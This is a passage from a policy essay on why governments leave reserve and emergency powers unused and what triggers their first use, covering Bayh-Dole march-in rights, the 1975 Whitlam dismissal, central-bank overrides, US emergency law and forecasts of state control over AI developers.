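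The Fabrazyme case is the most striking, because a drug shortage is close to what the health and safety ground describes. Refusing to use the power could also do harm. In *Bayh-Dole cases involving royalty free or march-in rights*, KEI, a group that campaigns for cheaper medicines, blames the 1997 decision for CellPro's bankruptcy and the loss of a device that some cancer doctors preferred.

These refusals offer some support for the argument that a power becomes politically harder to use each year it goes unused. In 1997 NIH warned that intervening for one company could make many others less willing to invest in federally funded medical technology. Universities made the same argument when the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published draft guidance in December 2023 that would let agencies consider a product's price. All 52 comments from universities opposed the draft.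 But NIH was already worried about investors when the Act was 17 years old, so the power may have been just as hard to use from the start. Nobody knows whether the fear is justified, because it would take an actual march-in to find out.

The public might not object to a first use. About 91 percent of the 51,762 comments on the draft supported it, though 98 percent of the comments followed one of nine templates. Of the 1,022 individually written comments, 656 were in favor. Political opposition would come mainly from universities, drug companies and investors, who are better organized than patients.

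Agencies would also struggle to use the march-in power, although in this case they never built the capacity to do so. An agency must show that its own money led to the invention, and GAO found that some patents omit the federal funding or describe it incorrectly. No court has interpreted the march-in provisions. The draft guidance did not define an unreasonable price, and as of December 2025 NIST had no timeline for finishing the guidance because the agencies could not agree. On two of the four grounds, practical use and public use, a march-in cannot take effect until the patent holder has exhausted all appeals.

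A simpler explanation for some of the disuse is that march-in is a poor tool for lowering drug prices. Many drugs have several patents, and an agency can license only those that came from federally funded research. GAO cites an academic estimate that just 18 of the 883 drugs approved between 1985 and 2022 were covered by such patents alone.

A convention against marching in does not seem to exist. Agencies have consistently declined to march in, but they did so because they found that the legal grounds were missing or that a license would not help. They did not claim that a rule forbade it. In January 2021 the first Trump administration proposed to rule out march-ins based only on price. The Biden administration dropped that provision and later drafted guidance that allowed price as one factor. Both administrations were arguing about when to use the power, which implies that they thought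 it was still usable.

### The Commerce Department's move against Harvard

On August 8, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Harvard's president, Alan Garber, accusing the university of breaching its obligations under federally funded research programs. IPWatchdog's *Lutnick Warns Harvard of Plan to March In on Patents* (2025) reports that the letter announced a plan to march in on Harvard's patents. CBS News reported that Lutnick gave Harvard until September 5 to prove its compliance and asked for a list of all patents from federal grants, with details of their licenses. The administration was already in several other disputes with the university, and a Harvard spokesperson called the move retaliation.

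The letter had little in common with the earlier petitions, which each concerned a particular product. Lisa Ouellette, a patent scholar at Stanford, told Higher Ed Dive that it set out no legal theory and might not even work as a punishment, since many universities make no money from their patents.

Commerce also seems to have skipped the required procedure. An agency must first notify the patent holder that it is considering a march-in and try to settle the matter informally. If that fails, it must send a formal notice that gives the facts and the field in which the new license would apply. *Are University Patents at Risk of Appropriation by the Government?*, a law firm's analysis on JD Supra, concluded that Lutnick had not done this. *March-In Rights Revisited*, by the law firm Quarles, notes that only the agency that funded an invention can start a march-in, and none appeared to have done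 so.

No march-in is publicly known to have followed, and GAO wrote in February 2026 that agencies had never exercised the power. Commerce turned to the idea of taking a share of universities' patent revenue, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP). The wider dispute continued in court, where the Justice Department sued Harvard for admissions data in February 2026. A judge dismissed the case in November because the department had again skipped legally required steps, as Harvard Magazine's *Judge Dismisses Case Demanding Harvard Admissions Data* explains.

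The Harvard episode is mixed evidence for the view that powers fade. The administration had an obvious motive but apparently did not complete a single march-in, and the difficulty of the procedure is a likely reason. But after 45 years of disuse, a cabinet secretary still announced one, for a purpose unrelated to drug shortages or neglected inventions. Harvard and companies that had licensed its patents had to take the letter seriously.

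### The dismissal of the Whitlam government in 1975

Under Australia's constitution, ministers hold office "during the pleasure of the Governor-General", who represents the monarch. By 1975 no governor-general had ever dismissed a federal government, and many Australians thought the power was obsolete. The governor-general was supposed to act on the prime minister's advice, and a prime minister was unlikely to advise their own dismissal.

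The crisis began in the Senate, where the opposition refused to vote on the bills that funded the government unless Prime Minister Gough Whitlam called an election. It could do this partly because two states had just broken another convention, under which a state parliament was expected to replace a senator who died or resigned with someone from the same party. In 1975 New South Wales and Queensland both replaced Labor senators with people Labor had not chosen, and Whitlam's party lost votes it needed.

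With money running out, Governor-General John Kerr dismissed Whitlam on November 11 and appointed the opposition leader, Malcolm Fraser, as caretaker. Kerr had seen a legal opinion, prepared for the government, that cast doubt on whether such a power could have survived so long without use. Chief Justice Garfield Barwick had privately advised Kerr that it did survive. That afternoon the House of Representatives voted no confidence in Fraser, but Kerr dissolved Parliament anyway. The Speaker asked the Queen to restore Whitlam, and her private secretary replied that the constitution left the decision to the governor-general. Fraser won the December election by a landslide.

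The supposed convention was weak when judged by Jennings's questions. No governor-general had dismissed a prime minister in 74 years, but a state governor had dismissed the premier of New South Wales in 1932. The rule had a good reason behind it, since elected politicians should choose the government, but Kerr's supporters also had a reason, which was that a government that cannot get money from Parliament should resign or face the voters. Most importantly, the people involved disagreed about whether any rule applied, since Whitlam was sure that Kerr had to follow advice and Kerr did not accept this.

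The other two mechanisms did not prevent the dismissal either. Kerr resigned in 1977 after two years of protests, but fear of a political backlash had not deterred him from dismissing the government. He needed only a signed letter, not staff or expertise, which suggests that a power is more likely to fade if using it takes a large organization. Freezing a company's assets is closer to Kerr's letter than to rationing metals, since banks carry out most of the work.

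A convention can still constrain a government without a court to enforce it, provided enough of the people involved accept it. In 1981 Canada's federal government planned to ask the British Parliament to amend the Canadian constitution, although eight of the ten provinces objected. In *Resolution to amend the Constitution*, the Supreme Court held that this would be legal but would breach a convention requiring substantial provincial consent. Three judges stressed that a breach carries no legal sanction and that conventions depend on politicians accepting them. The government went back to the provinces anyway and won the agreement of nine. Unlike Kerr in 1975, it faced a ruling that made it much harder to deny that the convention existed, even though the court could not have stopped it from going ahead.

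The political scientist Peter Russell told a Canadian parliamentary committee, in testimony published on openparliament.ca, that a convention ends when a prime minister refuses to keep following it. A company that relies on a convention against using a reserve power therefore depends on the views of whoever holds office, and the officeholder can change at the next election.

In 1977 Australians voted to write the rule on replacing senators into the constitution, so states can no longer ignore it. The vote did not change the governor-general's power to dismiss a prime minister, which no governor-general has used since.

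## The view that unused powers work as threats

An emergency power can go unused for decades if companies always do what the government asks. People who think unused powers work as threats see this disuse as success. They think a government uses the power only when the threat has failed, because a company doubts it or decides it can bear the consequences. This view would also explain why politicians defend powers that nobody has used, as Australia's parliament did in 2024.

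### When a company would give in to a threat

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a government asks an AI developer to delay a model and that the delay would cost the developer $200 million. If the developer refuses, ministers may activate a reserve power that would cost it $2 billion. A company that cares only about expected costs will comply when

chance of activation × loss from activation > cost of complying.

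The threshold is $200 million divided by $2 billion, or 10 percent.

An order that a court strikes down does little lasting damage, so the developer's expected loss depends on the chance that ministers act and then win in court. If the developer thinks there is a 30 percent chance that they act and a 50 percent chance that they then win, the combined chance is 15 percent. The expected loss is $300 million, so the developer complies. If years pass without any minister using the power, and the developer lowers its estimate of the chance that they act to 15 percent, the combined chance falls to 7.5 percent and the expected loss to $150 million, so the developer refuses.

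Nobody outside the company, including ministers, can see that estimate falling. The developer complies as long as the estimate is above 20 percent, so the public record shows no use of the power whether the estimate is 30 percent or 21. The record changes only when a company refuses, and the refusal may surprise ministers as much as anyone else.

Real companies also worry about losing their reputation or government contracts, and about their executives going to prison. Under the Defense Production Act, these worries matter far more than the fine, since avoiding a $10,000 fine could never justify spending $200 million on compliance. Under the EU AI Act, a company with $50 billion in turnover could be fined up to $1.5 billion. Avoiding that maximum fine would justify the same spending if the chance of receiving it were above about 13 percent.

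### The enforcement pyramid and the benign big gun

The fullest theory of how threats produce compliance comes from Ian Ayres, an American lawyer and economist, and John Braithwaite, an Australian criminologist. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), they argue that a regulator should begin with persuasion, punish companies that cheat and forgive those that start complying again, a strategy game theorists call tit-for-tat. It suits companies that want only to minimize their costs, because punishment makes cheating unprofitable. It also suits executives who want to obey the law. Braithwaite had met many such executives in his fieldwork on mines, drug companies and nursing homes, and thought that a regulator who treated them as crooks would lose their goodwill.

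Their enforcement pyramid turns this strategy into a series of steps. In their main example, the regulator first tries persuasion, then sends a warning letter, then imposes a civil fine. If the company still resists, the regulator prosecutes, then suspends its license, and finally revokes it. Most cases end at the persuasion stage because companies know that tougher measures will follow if they resist.

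The intermediate steps matter because a drastic sanction is a weak threat on its own. Ayres and Braithwaite give the example of taking a television station off the air, which is politically impossible for all but the most extraordinary offenses, and the station's owners know it. In the earlier illustration, tripling the loss to $6 billion would not help the government if doing so cut the combined chance to 3 percent, because the expected loss would be only $180 million. The steps also discourage stalling, because a company that expects to haggle has a reason to delay complying unless the penalties rise in the meantime.

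A "benign big gun" is a regulator that has enormous powers but hardly ever uses them. The term comes from a study that grouped 96 Australian agencies by how they enforced the law. The benign big guns rarely even prosecuted anyone. They included the Reserve Bank, Australia's central bank, which could take over banks and seize gold, and the Broadcasting Tribunal, whose approach one lawyer called "regulation by raised eyebrows". Ayres and Braithwaite predict that the more severe a regulator's harshest sanction is, the more the regulator can settle by persuasion.

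The evidence for this prediction is thin. Braithwaite's *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy* acknowledges that the data could not measure how effective the 96 agencies were. The quiet agencies may have had compliant industries, or they may have been too close to those industries to notice violations. Braithwaite's *Responsive regulation* lists a 2016 review of research on deterring corporate crime among later work that supports the theory. That review found the most consistent effects from combinations of measures, which is better evidence for the pyramid than for a sanction nobody uses. *Limits on Violence; Limits on Responsive Regulatory Theory* rejects the benign big gun as a general theory because nonviolent resistance movements succeed more often than armed ones, but that evidence has little to do with how companies respond to regulators.

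Ayres and Braithwaite also saw that an untested threat may be empty. They cite research on British water pollution inspectors, who won compliance by hinting at terrible consequences of prosecution when the fines were trivial. A company willing to go to court could have exposed the bluff. A regulator with real powers has a similar problem if the "firing mechanism" is "untested or rusty", because losing in court or retreating politically on the first attempt would show other companies that they could resist. They suggest that one famous victory over a powerful company could keep a threat credible for a long time. Officials may therefore need to use a power at least once for it to work well as a threat, so the theory is weakest for powers that have never been used.

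The EU AI Act is closer to a pyramid than the American statutes are, because its powers rise in steps from information requests to withdrawal from the market. An American president has few options between demanding information and issuing an allocation order or freezing a company's assets, and a gap like that makes a threat less believable.

### Scharpf's shadow of hierarchy

The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf studied why negotiations succeed as often as they do. In *Positive und negative Koordination in Verhandlungssystemen* (1993), he observes that the modern world has more coordination than markets, communities and chains of command can plausibly explain. His explanation, which he also sets out in English in *Games Real Actors Could Play* (1994), is that people usually negotiate inside a larger structure, which may be a network of lasting relationships or a hierarchy whose leaders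 could settle the matter themselves. Such a structure makes it easier for the parties to find solutions that benefit them all, and harder for them to strike deals at other people's expense. Negotiations under such a hierarchy take place in the "shadow of hierarchy".

On this view, a government with reserve powers does not need to utter a threat. Both sides know that it can issue an order if the talks fail, and this affects the terms they agree on. The developer in the illustration faced an expected loss of $300 million if it refused, so it would accept a deal costing $250 million even if the government never mentioned its powers. The terms of a voluntary agreement are therefore evidence of how strong the threat behind it is. If companies promise only what they would have done anyway, the threat is probably weak or absent.

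European environmental agreements give the idea some support. The prospect of legislation prompted industries to offer self-regulation, although the threat was weak by the time they carried it out. But companies sometimes cooperate without any threat. Meyer, in *Political Contestation in the Shadow of Hierarchy*, found that the freight industry developed standards for moving goods between ships, trains and trucks without a credible threat of government intervention. Those companies had an obvious interest in compatible equipment. Willing compliance is therefore not enough to show that a reserve power influenced companies.

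### The Bank of England's power over private banks

The best precedent involving private companies is section 4(3) of the Bank of England Act 1946. The Act nationalized the Bank of England but left the commercial banks in private hands. Section 4(3) let the Bank ask bankers for information and make recommendations to them if it thought this necessary in the public interest. If the Treasury authorized it, the Bank could issue binding directions to make them comply. The Bank could not make requests about a particular customer's affairs, and the Treasury had to let the banker make its case before authorizing a direction.

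The Treasury and the Bank have never used their powers of direction under section 4, according to *A balancing act in public ownership* (Hewitt, 2026). Hewitt works at the Bank, so this is better evidence than a database search that finds no uses, especially since the original Act put some of the Bank's communications with bankers under official secrets law.

Lord Catto, the Governor in 1945, wanted the powers to stay unused, and City AM's *On this day* (2026) quotes his hope that directions "will never be needed". He persuaded the Chancellor, Hugh Dalton, to drop a clause that would have let the Bank decide what proportions of different assets the banks should hold. He urged "One step at a time" in a note of their meeting that August.

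For the next quarter century the Bank controlled lending mostly through informal requests. In 1965, for example, it asked the banks to limit lending growth to 5 percent over the following year. The banks grumbled but usually complied, as the threat view predicts.

It is less clear that they did so because of section 4(3). The banks had followed the Bank's informal guidance before the power was created in 1946. They also depended on the Bank for emergency loans, so it had other ways to put pressure on them. When the largest banks overshot a lending limit in 1969, the Bank halved the interest it paid on the deposits it required from them. This substitute power was more like a sanction from the middle of the pyramid than the big gun at its top.

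The threat also depended on the Treasury and the Bank of England agreeing. In 1957 the Chancellor, Peter Thorneycroft, wanted the banks to cut their lending, but the Governor, Cameron Cobbold, would not order them to. Section 4(3) let the Treasury authorize a direction but not start one, so the government settled for a sharp rise in interest rates and a request that the banks hold their lending steady.

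Section 4 set no penalty for disobedience. Hansard's *Bank of England Treasury Directions* records that when a member of Parliament asked in 1973 why directions needed no enforcement powers, the minister John Nott cited an earlier Treasury memorandum. The Treasury had argued that directions would concern only major policy, where no Governor could deny the government's right to decide. This describes a convention more than a threat, and it explains why the Bank would obey the Treasury but not why a private bank would.

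The Bank of England case is therefore good evidence that a government can steer private companies for decades without issuing a binding order, but much weaker evidence that the companies complied because of the unused power.

### Australia's override of its central bank

Australian law has let the government overrule its central bank since 1945. Under section 11 of the Reserve Bank Act 1959, ministers who cannot agree with the bank can have the Governor-General issue an order that settles the policy. They must then put the order before Parliament along with the bank's objections. The power applies to a public body, so it is a less direct precedent than the British one, but politicians have debated its disuse much more openly.

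No government has used the override. Desi Australia (2025) reports that governments sometimes considered it, and that each time one side backed down or the two compromised. If this is right, the power affected decisions even though no order was issued. But it may have restrained ministers as well as the bank. An override would be very public and would probably harm the government, so the bank's board could hold its position and dare ministers to use it.

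In 2023 an independent review proposed repealing the override. According to a committee of the Parliament of Australia, the reviewers thought that the power's mere existence put the bank's independence at risk, and they pointed to higher inflation and worse economic results in countries where governments had intervened in monetary policy. They also told the committee that comparable countries had no such power, which is doubtful because a 1998 British law lets the Treasury direct monetary policy in extreme economic circumstances. Many members of the public objected that repeal would remove a check on unelected officials.

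The government accepted the proposal and introduced a bill that November. The bill would also have removed the Reserve Bank's power to set the lending policy of banks, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Treasury Laws Amendment (Reserve Bank Reforms) Bill 2023* (2023). This second power is closer to section 4(3) because it applies to private companies. The conservative opposition would not support the bill, so the government needed the Greens, a left-wing party, to pass it in the Senate. AAP's *Reserve Bank dual boards finally get green light* reports that under the deal they reached in 2024, Parliament kept the override, and the Greens said the power over bank lending would stay too. The Greens had earlier wanted the government to force an interest rate cut, but it refused.

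Parliament's decision shows many politicians thought the unused power was worth having. But the government had been willing to give it up, which suggests ministers did not think they gained much from the threat. The reviewers' argument also applies to private companies, because investors may charge more to fund a business that the government could take over or shut down, even if it never does.

### Threats that never reach a court

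Tim Wu, a law professor at Columbia University, defends threats on different grounds. An agency normally acts by writing a rule or deciding a case, and most legal scholars regard threats as a way of dodging both. Wu (2011) argues in *Agency Threats* that threats can be the better choice when an industry is changing fast and the facts are still unclear, as with a new technology. A warning letter or a speech is easier to revise than a rule if the agency is wrong. One of his examples is a 2004 speech in which Michael Powell, chairman of the US communications regulator, urged internet providers to let customers use the content and applications they chose. Wu finds informal methods much harder to justify in mature industries.

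Frontier AI clearly meets Wu's condition. But his argument is about when an agency should use threats, and it does not show that companies will give in to them.

Brito (2014), replying to Wu, objects that agencies often turn to informal methods to avoid the review a formal rule would receive, and that some of their threats are unenforceable. A company that gives in may have no order to challenge, and even one that wants to fight may struggle to get a ruling. The US Army Corps of Engineers, for example, threatened a farmer over a planned walnut orchard, and he could not get a hearing on whether the Corps was right. He could abandon the orchard, spend two years and $270,000 seeking a permit, or carry on and risk fines of $37,500 a day if the Corps later sued and won.

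Judges sometimes review threats. In *Ruling by bullying*, Álvarez Ugarte (2026) finds that American courts try to separate unlawful coercion from permissible persuasion but struggle to enforce the line. The cases that reach them are unusual because they require a company that resists or an outsider who sues. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), for example, the insurers had not sued, but the Supreme Court let the gun group pursue a claim that a New York official had pressured them to cut ties with it.

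This objection is serious, but it concerns whether threats are fair rather than whether they work, and a threat may work better because it avoids the courts. In the earlier illustration, the developer complied partly because it estimated that the government had a 50 percent chance of winning in court. That estimate could be far too high, but no judge will ever test it if the developer always complies. Álvarez Ugarte proposes making routine contacts between regulators and companies more transparent. That would reduce abuse and give researchers some record of threats that worked.

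### Voluntary testing of AI models

Several frontier AI developers let government experts test their models before release, although neither British nor American law generally requires it. In Britain, a government body called the AI Security Institute does the testing. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reports that the institute has again received early access to major American models. In the same 2026 announcement, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised to "legislate wherever necessary" and told developers not to release systems whose risks they could not control.

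This looks like cooperation in the shadow of hierarchy, but the threat behind it is weak. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, noted that the announcement contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers. Britain's emergency powers would poorly suit routine testing, so the threat is mainly that Parliament will pass a new law, perhaps giving the government a right of access to models. Developers would have plenty of warning and time to lobby against it.

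American experience gives a rough test of whether the threat matters. In August 2024, while President Biden's reporting order was still in force, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute early access to their models. After President Trump revoked the order, both companies kept working with the institute, which his administration soon renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. If fear of the order had been their main reason for cooperating, they would probably have stopped. They may have valued the government's expertise on weapons, or wanted good relations with a large customer. They may also have hoped to prevent a stricter law, in which case the threat view is still partly right.

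Testing also costs developers little compared with what a government might demand in a crisis. If early access costs a developer $5 million and defying the government could cost it $2 billion, complying makes financial sense once the chance that the government will carry out its threat exceeds 0.25 percent. For a delay to a model that costs $200 million, that chance would have to exceed 10 percent, which is 40 times as high. Cooperation on testing is therefore weak evidence of how developers would respond to a more expensive demand, and in February 2026 Anthropic refused one from the Pentagon despite the threat to invoke the Defense Production Act.

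## The view that unused powers wait for a crisis

Some scholars think that decades of disuse are poor evidence of whether a government will use a power in the future. The law remains in force, and a crisis, or an official who declares one, can give the government a reason to use it, perhaps for a purpose its drafters never considered. A company that accepts this view has little reason to feel safe because a power has gone unused.

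### Jackson's loaded weapon

The best-known statement of the worry that governments will use dormant powers in a crisis comes from a case about people rather than companies. In *Korematsu v. United States*, the US Supreme Court (1944) upheld the conviction of Fred Korematsu, an American citizen who had stayed near his California home after the army ordered people of Japanese ancestry to leave. Justice Robert Jackson wrote in dissent that once a court approves such an order, the principle behind it "lies about like a loaded weapon ready for the hand of any authority" that can plausibly claim an urgent need.

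Jackson was less worried about the military order than about a ruling that it was constitutional. An order usually ends with the emergency, and a later commander can revoke it, but later courts will build on the ruling. This had already happened with a night curfew on Japanese Americans. The Court upheld the curfew in 1943, insisting that it was deciding only about the curfew, but the majority in *Korematsu* relied on that ruling to uphold removing people from their homes.

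Jackson's metaphor fits unused standby statutes imperfectly. A legislature has approved them but no court has yet, so his warning applies most directly to what follows a first use. For example, if a court upheld a modest order against an AI developer, such as one giving the Pentagon early access to a model, the government could cite that ruling to defend a much harsher order.

Jackson also doubted that judges could check the army during a war, because they would have no real evidence and would end up taking the commander's word. He wanted courts to refuse to enforce an unconstitutional order, but not to stop the army from carrying it out. He thought the main restraint had to be political. On that point he was closer to defenders of wide executive discretion than the famous quotation suggests.

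### Weak limits and leftover laws

Goitein argues that American emergency law sets such weak limits that it has depended on presidents restraining themselves. The Brennan Center's *Emergency Powers*, which sets out her argument at length, concedes that this arrangement produced "remarkably few abuses" for decades. But no law required the restraint, so a president could abandon it without warning.

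Before 2019, presidents had declared only five emergencies under the National Emergencies Act for purposes other than economic sanctions. All five followed sudden events, such as the September 11 attacks and Hurricane Katrina. In February 2019, President Trump declared one because Congress had refused to pay for a border wall. Illegal crossings were then near a 40-year low. The Cato Institute notes that the declaration gave him access to military construction money under a 1982 law that presidents had used only twice, before the Gulf War and after September 11.

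In 2022 President Biden tried to cancel student debt under a 2003 law meant mainly for soldiers serving in Iraq and Afghanistan, but the Supreme Court blocked him. In 2025 President Trump declared nine emergencies in eight months. He also used the Alien Enemies Act of 1798 to deport Venezuelans, though presidents had previously used it only in three wars.

Goitein fears that this will continue, and she supports a reform that would end emergencies after 30 days unless Congress approved them. Her strongest evidence suggests that a president may not need a real crisis to use emergency powers. The law on declaring emergencies was the same in 2019 as in 2018, and nothing sudden had happened at the border. The change came from a president willing to use the law differently.

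The economic historian Robert Higgs offers one explanation for why so many old powers are available. In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), he argued that the US federal government grew in the 20th century mainly because of the two world wars and the Great Depression. According to Econlib's summary of his argument, the government's powers shrank after each crisis but never to their earlier level, a pattern Higgs called a ratchet effect. The Independent Institute, which published the book, says the government was three to six times as large in the 1980s as in 1900 by conventional measures.

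The economist Tyler Cowen objects that most of this growth would probably have happened without the wars. In a passage that Econlib (2014) quotes, he points out that Sweden avoided both world wars and had a fairly mild depression, yet its government became one of the largest in the developed world relative to its economy. Many Western governments were also expanding before 1914.

Cowen's objection is strong against Higgs's account of government spending, but it matters less for reserve powers. A statute can stay in force after a crisis without costing money or employing anyone, so legislators have little reason to repeal it. Even the 1976 reforms, which ended four old emergencies, left most of the underlying powers available for the next declaration.

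### The case for executive discretion

In *Crisis Governance in the Administrative State* (2009), the law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule describe much the same pattern and largely accept it. They think it "practically inevitable" that the executive will run the response to a serious crisis. Legislatures write general rules with past events in mind, and courts hear cases long after officials have acted. Because legislators know they understand the threat poorly and the public wants quick action, they hand power to the executive and hope it is used well. The argument draws on Carl Schmitt, a German jurist of the 1920s and 1930s who joined the Nazi party.

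The main example given for this view is the financial crisis of 2008. The Federal Reserve revived a 1932 law to lend to failing companies, including the insurer AIG. The Treasury asked Congress for $700 billion to buy mortgage-related assets. The House rejected the plan on September 29, and stock prices fell sharply. Four days later, Congress passed a version with more oversight but wider power to buy assets.

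The Treasury's next steps are a clear example of a power being put to a new use. Within weeks it gave up on buying mortgage assets and bought shares in banks instead. The White House then asked Congress for a law to rescue the carmakers and failed to get one. In December, when the power was less than three months old, the Treasury rescued them anyway with the money meant for the financial system, relying on the law's broad definition of a "financial institution".

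Posner and Vermeule would give up legal limits on the executive but keep political ones, according to The New Rambler Review's *Review of TO THE EDGE*. They note that the Bush administration defied several statutes after September 11 but sought authority from Congress in 2008. They attribute the change to the administration's loss of popularity and credibility, not to a difference in the law.

If this view is right, a company's safety depends heavily on politics. A popular president who wanted to use an old power against an unpopular company would face little resistance, which many AI developers would find worrying. But "inevitable" seems too strong, because the same paper reports that Congress substantially cut back the administration's proposals after September 11.

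### How an old law gets a new use

Congress passed the Trading with the Enemy Act in October 1917 to cut off trade with Germany and its allies. Section 5(b) let the president regulate foreign exchange and exports of gold and currency, and a 1918 amendment let him regulate hoarding too. In 1921 Congress ended most wartime laws but kept this one, when the government still held property it had seized from Germans.

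By early March 1933 depositors were emptying banks, and most states had closed or restricted theirs. Government lawyers thought that section 5(b) might support a national closure, on the theory that withdrawing gold and cash was hoarding. President Herbert Hoover, in his last days in office, doubted that he had the authority and would not act without the public support of his successor, Franklin Roosevelt. Roosevelt refused to give it, but after taking office he closed the banks with a proclamation that Hoover's officials had helped draft. Both men faced the same crisis under the same statute, so the crisis alone does not explain Roosevelt's decision.

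On March 9 Congress approved the closure after the fact. It also rewrote section 5(b) to cover any national emergency the president declared, as well as war. This turned a doubtful improvisation into a permanent peacetime power. Jackson later warned that courts could do much the same. In 1968 President Lyndon Johnson used the power to limit American companies' investments abroad, relying on the emergency President Truman had declared over Korea 17 years earlier. Congress did not confine the Act to wartime again until 1977, when it passed the International Emergency Economic Powers Act for use in peacetime.

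Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 lets the president restrict imports if the Commerce Department finds that they threaten to impair national security. Before 2017 the government had opened 26 investigations under the section, and presidents had restricted trade, mostly in oil, after six of them. The last of the six was President Ronald Reagan's ban on Libyan crude in 1982.

In March 2018 Trump used section 232 to impose tariffs of 25 percent on steel and 10 percent on aluminum. Defense Secretary James Mattis had told Commerce that the military needed only about 3 percent of American production of each metal. Commerce relied instead on a broad reading of "national security" that included industries critical to the economy. The statute partly supports this reading, because it requires officials to consider the nation's economic welfare. But Commerce had used the same reading in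 2001, when it investigated iron ore and semi-finished steel and found no threat.

Trump later extended the tariffs to other goods, including cars and copper. The Supreme Court's 2026 ruling against his emergency tariffs did not affect these ones, because it concerned a different law.

The country faced a genuine emergency in 1933 that the statute barely fit, whereas the wording fit fairly well in 2018 even though there was no sudden emergency. Both presidents used an existing law to act before Congress did, and benefited from wording that left much to their judgment. The Defense Production Act's definition of national defense is similarly broad.

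### Forecasts of a government takeover of AI

Several writers on AI expect a similar turn toward state control, but most give old emergency laws only a small role. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known forecast in *IV. The Project* (2024), a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would have some form of project to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.

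Aschenbrenner's analogy was the early weeks of COVID-19, when officials dismissed the danger until shortly before the country shut down and Congress spent trillions of dollars. With AI, the trigger might be a system that hacked critical systems on its own, or the discovery that Chinese spies had infiltrated the leading developers. He did not think the government would necessarily own the project. Developers and cloud companies might form a joint venture with the government under defense contracts, or merge "voluntarily" (his quotation marks). Congress would provide the money.

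Convergence Analysis, a research group, argued later in 2024 that a single project was unlikely because the companies were too large and too important to the economy, and because the government could get most of what it wanted with less trouble. The group predicted "soft nationalization", a gradual build-up of controls. These might start with reporting rules and inspections, then move to government approval for large training runs or seats on company boards, with full public ownership as a last resort.

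Two other works give reserve powers a larger role. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) suggests that the Defense Production Act could produce something close to nationalization in practice, though it accepts that this is contested, especially without approval from Congress or the courts. Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* argues that the president could use export controls and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act to stop a developer from moving abroad. Using these powers would not require a vote in Congress, whereas taking ownership of the company would.

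Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, expect governments to become more involved as AI gains military and economic importance. One of their four scenarios is an American national project, but they consider it dangerous and would prefer an internationally coordinated halt. Grogan (2026) wrote *The End of the Foundation Model Era* shortly after the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He expects the government to bring AI under its authority, as it has with other strategic technologies, and thinks the designation confirmed that this shift was already underway. In his view, the government will exert control through open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights. A government that has the weights can use the model whatever the developer's policies are, so it would not need to activate any emergency law.

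By early December 2026, the US government had announced no project of the kind Aschenbrenner described, and the leading American developers were still private companies. His deadline has not passed, but something close to one of his triggers happened in the spring, when Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release because of its hacking ability. The government responded mildly. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes an executive order, issued soon afterward, that rejected licensing and set up a voluntary 30-day process for giving the government access to models before release. In September the developers signed another voluntary agreement at the White House.

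Soft nationalization has been a more accurate forecast. In mid-2026 the government directed a temporary restriction on access to Fable 5, a public version of a Mythos-class model, because officials believed users could bypass its safeguards. The Cairo Review concludes that officials and companies improvised the process and that it remained unclear who had the authority to decide. Trump has also said he "might" take government stakes in two developers, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*.

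These events fit the forecast, but almost any new government involvement in AI would too, so the forecast is hard to prove wrong. They are also weak evidence that governments will take control through old emergency laws, because most of the steps so far have been voluntary or commercial. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that in late November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that Congress give the government authority to block training or releases. He would have less reason to suggest this if existing law clearly provided that authority.

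The forecasts also tend to treat taking control of AI resources and halting AI development as the same kind of control. Trump has rejected calls to slow AI development, citing competition with China. In a crisis, an administration with that priority might use old emergency powers to get models or computing capacity for itself, but have no interest in halting development.

### Crises in which officials left the power alone

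One objection to this view is that its supporters count the times officials used emergency powers and overlook the crises in which they used none. Historians write about the bank closure of 1933, but they have little to write about when an emergency law goes unused. The Brennan Center itself recounts that Trump's allies urged him to use emergency powers to stay in office after the 2020 election, and that he did not use them. Even in 2008, the government rescued AIG but let the investment bank Lehman Brothers fail.

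The objection does not undermine the claim that old powers remain available. It does undermine the stronger claim that a crisis will bring a particular power into use. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a president has 137 standby powers and a 3 percent chance of using each one in any given crisis. On average the president will use about four of them per crisis, so a historian will always have fresh examples. A company worried about one particular power will see it used in only 3 crises out of 100. Over ten crises, the chance that a president uses that power at least once is

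1 − 0.97<sup>10</sup> ≈ 26 percent.

The historian and the company could therefore reasonably reach very different conclusions from the same record. To replace the invented 3 percent with a real estimate, researchers would need to count the crises in which officials could have used a power and chose not to.

The calculation also assumes that crises are independent of each other, which is doubtful. Uses since 2019 have come in clusters, because a president willing to stretch one old law is usually willing to stretch several. A company that relied on the long-run average would probably overestimate its risk under a cautious president and underestimate it under a bold one.

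## What set off first use in earlier cases

There seems to be no full list of crises in which officials left an old power unused, but some of these crises are well documented, as are several first uses. The cases are too few to show how often officials use such powers, but they allow a rough check on whether long disuse, a company's refusal or the lack of another option matters most.

### Radio, telegraph and telephone, 1914 to 1919

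The Radio Act of 1912, a forerunner of section 706, let the president close or take over radio stations in time of war, public peril or disaster. In August 1914, after war broke out in Europe, President Woodrow Wilson banned American stations from handling unneutral messages. He told the Navy to enforce the ban, and it placed censors in commercial stations.

In September the American Marconi company's station at Siasconset, on Nantucket, handled a message from a British cruiser about supplies. When the Navy demanded an explanation, the company replied that the government had no right to censor it. Attorney General Thomas Gregory advised that the president could close the station or run it. The United States was at peace, so the 1912 law did not clearly apply, and Gregory relied mainly on the president's general responsibility for foreign relations. The Navy closed the station and let it reopen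 a few months later, after the company agreed to follow the rules.

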